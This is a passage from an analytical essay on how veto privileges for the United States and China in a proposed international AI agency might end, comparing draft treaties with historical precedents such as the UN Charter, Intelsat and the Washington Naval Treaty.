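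Most states that left would lose their chips and still be subject to the ban, and threatening to leave would gain them very little at a review. The two founders are in a different position, because if either left the AI agreement, the other would probably see little reason to stay. Scher and colleagues note that the 1987 treaty banning American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles also had unlimited duration, and it collapsed after the United States withdrew in 2019.

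The draft is ambitious, but it fits the present talks better than that suggests because MIRI expects governments to reach it in steps. They would first make joint commitments on how not to use AI, then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of large training runs. The 2026 dialogue covers some of the same topics. The Council and its vetoes would come only at the end, when both governments would know much more about what a veto is worth to them.

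### The book's draft: reserved seats that nobody can remove

The earlier draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency. Every party would have one vote in the agency's conference, which would meet at least once a year, decide general policy and elect ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council for two-year terms. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other five seats but would have no veto there. Each member of the Executive Council would have one vote.

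Most decisions need a majority, which is eight votes if all fifteen members take part. Choosing or dismissing the Director-General takes two-thirds, or ten votes. The ten elected members could therefore pass any decision even if all five permanent members voted against it. Ten members also make a quorum, so the five could not stop the Council by staying away. A majority can order an inspection in the United States or China, though the inspected country has some protection because it must approve the inspectors.

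Emergency changes to the training limits also last 30 days here, but a simple majority of those voting can make them permanent. A single government that wants a looser ban would need support from others.

This privilege is closer to the IAEA's designated seats than to the Security Council veto, and it is much smaller than the one in the MIRI draft. It would be harder to remove. The parties formally consider an amendment only if a third of them support it, and every party must then accept it. If the Council recommends the change, the process is quicker. The change takes effect unless a party rejects it within 90 days, so a government that ignores the proposal counts as agreeing. At the IAEA, by contrast, governments have held up the 1999 amendment for a generation by not responding to it.

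But a single objection still defeats an amendment on either route. Each of the five could therefore keep its reserved seat for as long as it wished, and Britain or France could do so even if they came to matter little in AI. Small states could protect the elected seats in the same way. Giving every party a veto over amendments preserves whatever privileges the original text contains, though the veto isn't a great-power privilege in itself.

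The reviews take place every three years in Geneva and are open to all parties. They can't change the treaty, which has unlimited duration and the same 12-month withdrawal clause.

The United States and China seem unlikely to accept this Council, since the other members could order inspections on their territory and tighten the rules over their objections. The only concession the draft offers them is a guaranteed seat. Scher and colleagues may have given the two countries control in their draft for this reason. Neither draft includes the compromise that negotiators reached in other fields, a strong initial privilege with a fixed date for ending or reducing it.

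### MacAskill's draft: an American majority until 2045

MacAskill's proposed "Intelsat for AGI", modelled on Intelsat, would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could buy in later. He would encourage China to join but assumes that the United States would not accept it as a founder.

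Votes depend on equity, of which the United States has 52 per cent and the other eight founders share 15 per cent. The draft reserves 10 per cent for all countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. Later members can buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies may also buy some of that 23 per cent, but their shares carry no votes.

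An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, so the United States can make it alone. Major decisions, such as which company does the work, when to release a model and any amendment to the treaty, need two-thirds of the votes. If countries buy all the available equity, the members other than the United States have 15 + 10 + 23 = 48 per cent, which is 18.7 points short of what they would need to amend the treaty without American consent. No other country could block an amendment alone. Even if China bought the whole 23 per cent, it would have about a quarter of the votes, less than the third it would need.

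MacAskill supports the two-thirds rule because he thinks it puts meaningful limits on American power in the most important decisions. Whether it does depends on who buys the 23 per cent. The next table assumes that the reserved 10 per cent carries votes and that unsold shares and shares owned by companies don't count.

| Part of the 23% that other countries own | Total votes | American share | Can the others reach two-thirds? | Can the United States reach it alone? |
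|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 100 | 52.0% | No | No |
| 10 | 87 | 59.8% | No | No |
| 1 | 78 | 66.7% | No | Yes, exactly |
| 0 | 77 | 67.5% | No | Yes |

The last row could describe the project's first day, before any later member has bought shares. If shares are counted as in that row, the United States could then amend the treaty by itself, but the draft doesn't specify how to count them. If unsold and company shares stay in the total, the United States always needs partners, and with all eight other founders it would reach 67 per cent, just enough to amend the treaty.

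In the explanatory part of the note, major decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. MacAskill left this further safeguard out of the treaty text, perhaps by oversight. With it, the United States could not amend the treaty alone under any way of counting, but the other members would still need American consent.

### What happens in 2045

The American majority is supposed to be temporary. MacAskill lists avoiding the lock-in of major decisions among the project's aims, and the treaty's opening describes the arrangement as interim. Definitive arrangements must follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI arrives in 2032, the deadline is 2037, but if it arrives in 2042, the deadline is 2045, which leaves the members only three years.

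If the members can't agree on when AGI arrived, an expert committee settles the date. The draft does not specify who appoints the committee. Appointments are not on its list of major decisions, so a simple majority would presumably be enough, and the United States has one. A committee friendly to the United States could delay the start of the five years. The 2045 date limits how much this would achieve, which makes the clause much better than the open-ended condition that let governments postpone the Charter review.

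As at Intelsat, the interim rules would nevertheless cover the period when the most important decisions were made. MacAskill thinks superintelligence may well follow AGI very quickly. While the United States had its majority and veto, the project would choose what values to train into its systems, when to deploy them and whether to release them to others.

The draft also specifies less about the end of the interim period than Intelsat's interim agreement, which settled who had to call a conference and which rules applied until the conference succeeded. MacAskill sets only a date for reaching a definitive agreement, without requiring anyone to convene the talks or specifying how members would vote at them. If a definitive agreement counts as an amendment, it needs two-thirds of the votes and therefore American consent.

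The draft also has no provision for what happens if 2045 arrives without a new agreement. Lawyers could argue that the interim treaty continues until the members replace it, as Intelsat's did, in which case the United States would keep its 52 per cent. They could also argue that the treaty ends in 2045 because it has a final date. The members' promise not to train large models outside the project would then lapse, and ownership of the project's AI systems would be in dispute, with half of its computing power in the United States.

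MacAskill relies on physical checks as much as legal ones to prevent the United States from taking over the project. He wants the leaders of all the founding members to have switches that can shut down the project's data centres. If technically possible, he would also encrypt the models so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These checks would give the other founders bargaining power in 2045 if they still worked and the United States had not built a separate system. But they too appear only in the explanatory part of the note, so the treaty text doesn't oblige anyone to install them.

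## What the cases have in common, and a ten-year AI veto tested against them

None of the three AI drafts sets a date when the United States or China would lose a veto, so older treaties are the best guide to how such a date might work. The table compares them on the five questions from the opening section, combining who decided and by what majority in one column, and also gives the result.

| Privilege | Promise about its end | Who decided, by what majority | If states agreed on nothing | Result |
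|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council veto | A vote in the tenth year on holding a review | Two-thirds of UN members, including all five holders, to ratify a change | The veto stays | The review conference never met |
| Five states' exemption in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | A decision after 25 years on the treaty's length | A majority of all parties | Unclear | Permanent since 1995 |
| American majority in Intelsat | A report and a conference by set dates | Two-thirds of the members, with two-thirds of the quotas | The majority stays | Cut to 40 per cent in 1973 |
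| Comsat's role as Intelsat's manager | Expiry after six years | No vote needed | The role ends | Ended in 1979 |
| Reserved seat on the seabed Council | A review 15 years after mining began | Three-quarters of the parties | The seat stays | States removed the review in 1994 |
| Peacekeepers' immunity from the International Criminal Court | Expiry after 12 months unless renewed | Nine of 15 Council members, with no veto | The immunity ends | Renewed once, ended in 2004 |
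| Snapback of sanctions on Iran | Expiry after ten years | Nine of 15 Council members, with no veto | The right ends | Used in 2025, weeks before expiry |
| IAEA seats for the most advanced states | A vote in 1961 on holding a review | Two-thirds of the members to accept a change | The seats stay | No review, and ten seats became 13 |
| American veto at the IMF | A review of quotas at least every five years | 85 per cent of the votes | The veto stays | American share halved, veto kept |
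| Jones Act exemption at the WTO | A review every two years | All members, by consensus | The exemption stays | Still in force |

### Defaults, control and the treaty around the privilege

Two of the ten cases give no evidence about the effect of the default outcome. States removed the seabed review before anyone could use it, and nobody knew for certain what would happen to the Non-Proliferation Treaty if no plan won a majority in 1995. In five of the other eight cases, the privilege continued if states agreed on nothing, and all of those privileges except the one in Intelsat still exist. In the remaining three, the privilege ended if states agreed on nothing, and two did end that way. The third was the snapback, which France, Germany and the United Kingdom used before it expired.

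A state's power to block changes to its privilege only partly explains whether the privilege lasts. The permanent members can refuse to ratify an amendment to the Charter, and they have kept their veto. But the United States could have stopped the new Intelsat agreement in much the same way, and it joined. At the IAEA, no state has a veto over amendments, yet the advanced states have more reserved seats than they had in 1957. The obstacle to change there is the number of governments that must act. If a privilege continues in the meantime, a rule that requires 120 governments to act protects it about as well as a veto would.

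Control over later changes to a treaty seems to matter most when states decide whether to join. Under Article 155 of the seabed treaty, three-quarters of the parties could have rewritten the mining rules for the rest, and none of the five permanent members joined before that clause was removed. They did join the IAEA, even though two-thirds of its members can amend its Statute. But their privilege there was only a Board seat with one vote, and most of the Board supported the Western powers.

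It also matters whether the privilege can end without ending the treaty. When the peacekeepers' immunity lapsed, the court and the peacekeeping missions continued, and the members who let it lapse gave up nothing they wanted. When Comsat's contract ran out, the satellites stayed in orbit under new management. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty could not end the nuclear powers' privilege separately in 1995, because letting the treaty lapse would also have released their neighbours from the promise not to build a bomb.

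Power shifted during the term in most of these cases, but the effect depended on each side's alternatives to the treaty. In Intelsat the American lead shrank and the other members gained alternatives, so the majority became less useful to the United States. The United States let the immunity go partly because it had collected bilateral agreements that gave it much the same protection. At the IMF the American share fell steadily, and in the 1970s Washington used the votes it still had to raise the threshold before it lost its veto under the old one. A state that sees its privilege weakening may therefore use its remaining power to preserve it.

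### How much ten cases can prove

Suppose the clauses made no difference, and three of the eight comparable privileges were going to end whatever the text provided. There are 56 ways to choose those three, and in 16 of them at least two are privileges set to end by default, as in the actual cases. Chance alone would therefore produce a split at least this lopsided about 29 per cent of the time, so the cases are weak evidence for any pattern.

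That calculation is also too generous, because the cases are not a random sample. They are famous or well documented, and they overlap. Comsat's expiry date came out of the same negotiations that cut the American vote, so the two are hardly separate events. The United States held, or was meant to hold, all ten privileges, alone or with others, so some of the clauses' apparent effect may be due to American politics.

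Causation may also run the other way, since a great power will more readily accept a real end date for something it can spare, such as a management contract. The immunity is better evidence on this point, because its 12-month limit came from the Rome Statute and Washington wanted something longer. But none of the ten cases in the table is a veto that expires by default while the standing organisation it applies to continues, which is the arrangement small states would want in an AI agency.

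The stronger evidence is how governments reacted to the default within the cases. In 2004 seven members of the Security Council could end the immunity by abstaining. In 2025 the three European governments timed their complaint against Iran to finish before their right expired. After 1955 a UN committee could postpone the Charter conference repeatedly because delay had no consequences for its members. These examples don't establish how often a given clause works, but they make it hard to believe that the default is irrelevant.

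### The Washington Naval Treaty

The naval treaty that five powers signed in Washington in February 1922 fits the pattern badly. Its privilege continued by default, but a state without the privilege ended it.

Under the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), the United States and the British Empire could each replace their battleships and other large warships up to a total of 525,000 tons. Japan's limit was 315,000 tons, 60 per cent of the American or British limit, and France and Italy had 175,000 each. Japan had the same 60 per cent in aircraft carriers. The treaty also froze fortifications on many Pacific islands and limited any new battleship to 35,000 tons.

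The five powers could change the ratios only by mutual agreement. The United States had to call a conference as soon as possible after eight years to consider what changes "technical and scientific developments" might require. Any power could also ask for a conference if changed circumstances affected its security, but neither conference could impose anything on a power that objected.

The treaty was to run until the end of 1936 and then continue, unless one of the five powers gave two years' notice. A single notice would end it for all five, whereas a state that leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty releases only itself. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*.

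Japan objected to the privilege itself. Its ambassador in Washington explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that it wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or sharply limit aggressive warships. Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, and none would. It wanted the same upper limit for every power and regarded its lower ratio as an injury to national prestige.

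In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American Secretary of State, Hull (1934), accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty. He argued that nations should have equal security, which didn't require equal armaments because their defensive needs differ. He noted that the limits would last until the end of 1936, leaving two years to negotiate. The powers met in London in December 1935, Japan walked out the next month, and the limits on total tonnage expired on schedule. In November 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

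Japan could do this because it had its own shipyards and did not depend on the treaty, unlike most of the small states in the other cases. But ending the ratio also freed its rivals, including the United States, from limits on their fleets. Once the United States began to build in earnest in 1940, Japan had no chance of keeping up.

In 1930 the powers signed another naval treaty, in London. Most of it also expired at the end of 1936, but its section on submarine warfare had no time limit. So governments already knew how to let one part of a treaty lapse and keep another. But they could hardly have kept the ratios while letting the tonnage limits lapse, because the two were the same thing.

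### An AI agency in its tenth year

A hypothetical AI agency starts work in 2030 with 100 member states. It limits the size of training runs, the computations that produce AI models, and inspects data centres. For ten years the United States and China can each veto its decisions, but not a vote about the veto itself. In 2040 each member has one vote, and majorities are calculated from all 100 members, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The promise about the veto could take any of four forms.

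| Clause | In 2040, if states agree on nothing | Who can keep the veto | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A review, with changes that both holders must ratify | Treaty and veto continue | Either holder alone | The other members, if both holders agree |
| (b) The treaty ends unless a majority extends it | Treaty and veto end | 51 members | 50 members, who also end the treaty |
| (c) An interim agreement runs until replaced | Treaty and veto continue | Either holder alone, if the replacement needs both | The other members, if both holders agree |
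| (d) The veto lapses unless two-thirds renew it | The treaty continues and the veto ends | 67 members | 34 members |

How governments use these powers depends on how they rate the possible results. The scores below are invented, and higher is better. They are based on the assumption that the agency collapses if either the United States or China leaves.

| | Agency with vetoes | Agency without vetoes | No agency |
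|---|---|---|---|
| A typical member | 6 | 10 | 2 |
| A veto-holder with a short lead in AI, or none | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| A veto-holder with a long lead in AI | 10 | 7 | 8 |

A typical member dislikes the vetoes but would much rather have the agency than not. A veto holder with a short lead also needs the agency, because its rival could overtake it, while one with a long lead can do well alone.

### Clauses (a) and (c): the holders must agree to the end

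Clause (a) is the Charter's arrangement with a guaranteed meeting. The conference meets in 2040, and perhaps 98 members recommend ending the vetoes. Each holder gets 10 if the vetoes stay and 7 if they end, so they don't both ratify, and the vetoes stay. One holder could even ratify and win general approval, confident that the other won't. Members who threaten to leave would drop from 6 to 2, so nobody believes them, and the holders don't need to make threats.

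A few members might have a stronger threat. According to Forethought's history of Intelsat, the United States depends on its allies more for advanced AI than it did for satellites, because nobody can currently replace TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands in the chip industry. A companion Forethought proposal says such countries could threaten to withhold chips or equipment, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI, or ban their citizens from working on American projects. If measures like these lowered a holder's score for keeping the veto from 10 to below 7, the holder would ratify.

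That leverage may not last ten years. It would shrink if the United States built its own chip industry or owned enough chips. Countries that supply the industry would therefore do better to demand a firm date in 2030 than to count on their bargaining power at a review in 2040.

Clause (c) gives the holders the same protection but requires governments to meet and draft a replacement. A holder that dislikes the result must reject a finished text in public. This was enough at Intelsat, once the organization had made its early choices and the American majority had lost much of its value.

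An AI agency might follow the same path if its hardest decisions, such as what to ban and how to inspect, came early. But the hardest decisions could easily come late, when the systems are more powerful. The veto would also protect military secrets, which were hardly at stake in Intelsat. For the other members, clause (c) looks only a little better than clause (a).

### Clause (b): voting on the whole treaty

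Under clause (b) the two holders have two votes out of 100 and no formal control over the result. They hardly need that control, because a typical member prefers 6 to 2 and so votes to extend the treaty with the vetoes intact.

Sixty members could take the bolder step of announcing that they will vote for extension only if the United States and China first ratify an amendment ending the vetoes. A holder with a short lead that believes them will give in, because it gets 7 points without its veto and 4 from a lapse. If it doesn't believe them and keeps its veto, each of the 60 must choose between 6 points from extension and 2 from a lapse when the vote comes. A lapse would cost the holder six points and each member four, so both sides have reason to back down, and the outcome depends on who does so first.

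The 60 would also have to stick together, because 40 members are already willing to extend and the holders need only 11 more. The non-aligned countries couldn't agree on a common position in 1995. Forethought advises smaller democracies to form a coalition before negotiating with the United States about founding an AI project, and the advice would also apply to a vote like this one.

Even a united coalition fails against a veto holder with a long lead, because that holder would rather let the treaty end than give up its veto. It scores 8 without the agency and 7 in an agency without vetoes.

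### Clause (d): the veto lapses and the treaty stays

Under clause (d), the members get what they want by doing nothing. The vetoes lapse unless 67 members vote to renew them, so 34 can end them by not voting. A holder with a short lead may threaten to withdraw, but withdrawing would take it from 7 to 4, so the others can ignore the threat.

A holder with a long lead, by contrast, would rise from 7 to 8 by leaving, so its threat to leave is believable. The members must then choose between an agency with vetoes, worth 6 to them, and no agency, worth 2. Sixty-seven of them vote to renew, so the veto survives a clause designed to end it, and nobody has broken the treaty.

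In this example, the outcome depends on whether a holder's score outside the agency is above or below 7. Burdensome exit terms could lower that score. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would make a departing state surrender its large chip clusters, which might turn an 8 into a 5. But if the United States or China refused, no one except possibly the other could take its chips by ordinary means. A state that expects to lead will also resist such terms from the start. According to *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, a state that expects to become more powerful gives up future opportunities when it agrees to provisions that make leaving burdensome.

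The wording of clause (d) matters too. If two-thirds of those voting were enough and only 60 members voted, 40 could renew the veto. If the clause didn't limit the length of a renewal, one vote could make the veto permanent, just as one decision made the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. And if the treaty used the amendment rule in Scher and colleagues' draft, which lets the Council's members change the text by themselves, the United States and China could delete clause (d) in 2039.

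### A lead that grows during the term

Intelsat's members accepted an American majority because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. Forethought's history acknowledges that if American dominance in AI increases instead, the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control. Smaller states usually accept a deadline because they expect to be stronger when it arrives, and in that case their expectation would be wrong.

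Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme version. If the first project to build human-level AI moved quickly to superintelligence, it might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm its rivals before any review fell due. The project could then choose whether to honour its promises. The note presents this as speculative, and its likelihood depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated AI progress is.

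The same note nevertheless recommends a time-bound arrangement with a binding duty to renegotiate, on the grounds that people will design better institutions after more thought and with AI's help. That is a good reason to avoid permanent rules, but it doesn't explain who would make the leading project renegotiate. In the scenario the note describes, the other governments might be unable to.

Leads can also be short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. With a gap that small, neither power could be sure of doing better outside the agency, and clause (d) would have a fair chance of working. It would help if votes didn't depend on technological strength. Intelsat tied votes to use, which worked against the leader, but an agency that tied votes to computing power might give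 a growing share of the renewal vote to the state that was pulling ahead.

If one of the two pulled ahead, the other would probably want to keep its own veto as protection. The rivals could then lobby for renewal together, for opposite reasons, much as Washington and Moscow both worked for the permanent extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995.

### Ten years is a long time in AI

In 1922 the naval powers thought it sensible to wait eight years before discussing new technology. Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts, from 2025 or earlier, that AI will automate AI research between 2028 and 2033, and they think that could lead to far more capable systems within months or a couple of years. A veto lasting from 2030 to 2040 would continue for seven years after 2033.

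The agency's limits would also weaken over time. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, a fixed limit would allow nearly 60,000 times as much effective computation after ten years (3¹⁰ = 59,049). Even if controls on research slowed the fall to one-third a year, the factor would be about 58. Either holder could block every attempt to tighten the limit until its veto expired in 2040, which might be too late to matter.

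A shorter term, with a first vote in 2033, would give a lead less time to grow and weaken the threat to leave. But the members would know less about how the holders used their vetoes, and might renew out of caution. Governments could instead tie the vote to an event, such as AI reaching a certain ability, but unless the treaty also set a fixed date, they could put the vote off for ever, as they did with the Charter conference.

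### When the limits end with the veto

Clause (b) has a further danger in AI. If the extension fails, the inspections and the limits on training runs end on the same day as the vetoes, leaving the leading developers unrestricted. Governments would prepare for this, as they might have done under a nuclear ban with an end date. They could stockpile chips within the rules and be ready to start large runs as soon as the limits ended.

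When the naval limits ended, other countries had some time to respond because the Yamato took four years to complete, whereas an AI training run takes months. Koremenos's theory of finite terms therefore gives reasons both for and against an expiry date here, since negotiators would want an escape from rules whose effects they can't foresee but would also fear the effects of a lapse.

Ending only the veto avoids most of this, but a bare majority of members might then vote to loosen the limits to get faster access to AI. Scher and colleagues defend their consensus rule as protection against that pressure. The drafters of clause (d) could address it by letting the vetoes over tighter limits and inspections lapse, while still requiring a large majority, including both powers, to loosen anything.

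### The case for a permanent veto

An agency can't force the United States or China to obey. If either were outvoted on something vital, it would ignore the decision or leave, and the agency might fail just when it was needed. Scher and colleagues argue that decision-making should reflect "the underlying geopolitical realities", and a permanent veto keeps the agency from issuing orders it can't enforce. It also avoids a crisis in the tenth year, because there would be no vote for a country to threaten to leave over. Delegates at San Francisco heard much the same argument in 1945.

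This is a strong case for a veto in 2030 but a weaker one for a veto in 2060, because the realities may change. If the two powers are still indispensable in 2040, the members have strong reason to renew, as they do in the example when the threat to leave is believable. If the powers are no longer indispensable, a permanent veto still protects them without good reason, and no one can remove it. Scher and colleagues themselves describe the two countries' position as holding "today and for the foreseeable future", which fits a renewable veto better than a permanent one.

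A weakness of this reply is that thirty-four governments might let the veto lapse out of resentment or inattention, wrongly believing that a threat to leave was a bluff. That mistake would be serious in a trade body, but it could be far worse in an agency meant to prevent a catastrophe. Drafters could reduce the risk by holding the renewal vote in 2038, two years before the veto lapsed, and allowing a second vote in 2040. Hull counted on two years of talks in 1934 and got nothing from them, but the naval powers were arguing over limits that would expire if the talks failed. Here the limits would stay in force as long as both powers remained members.
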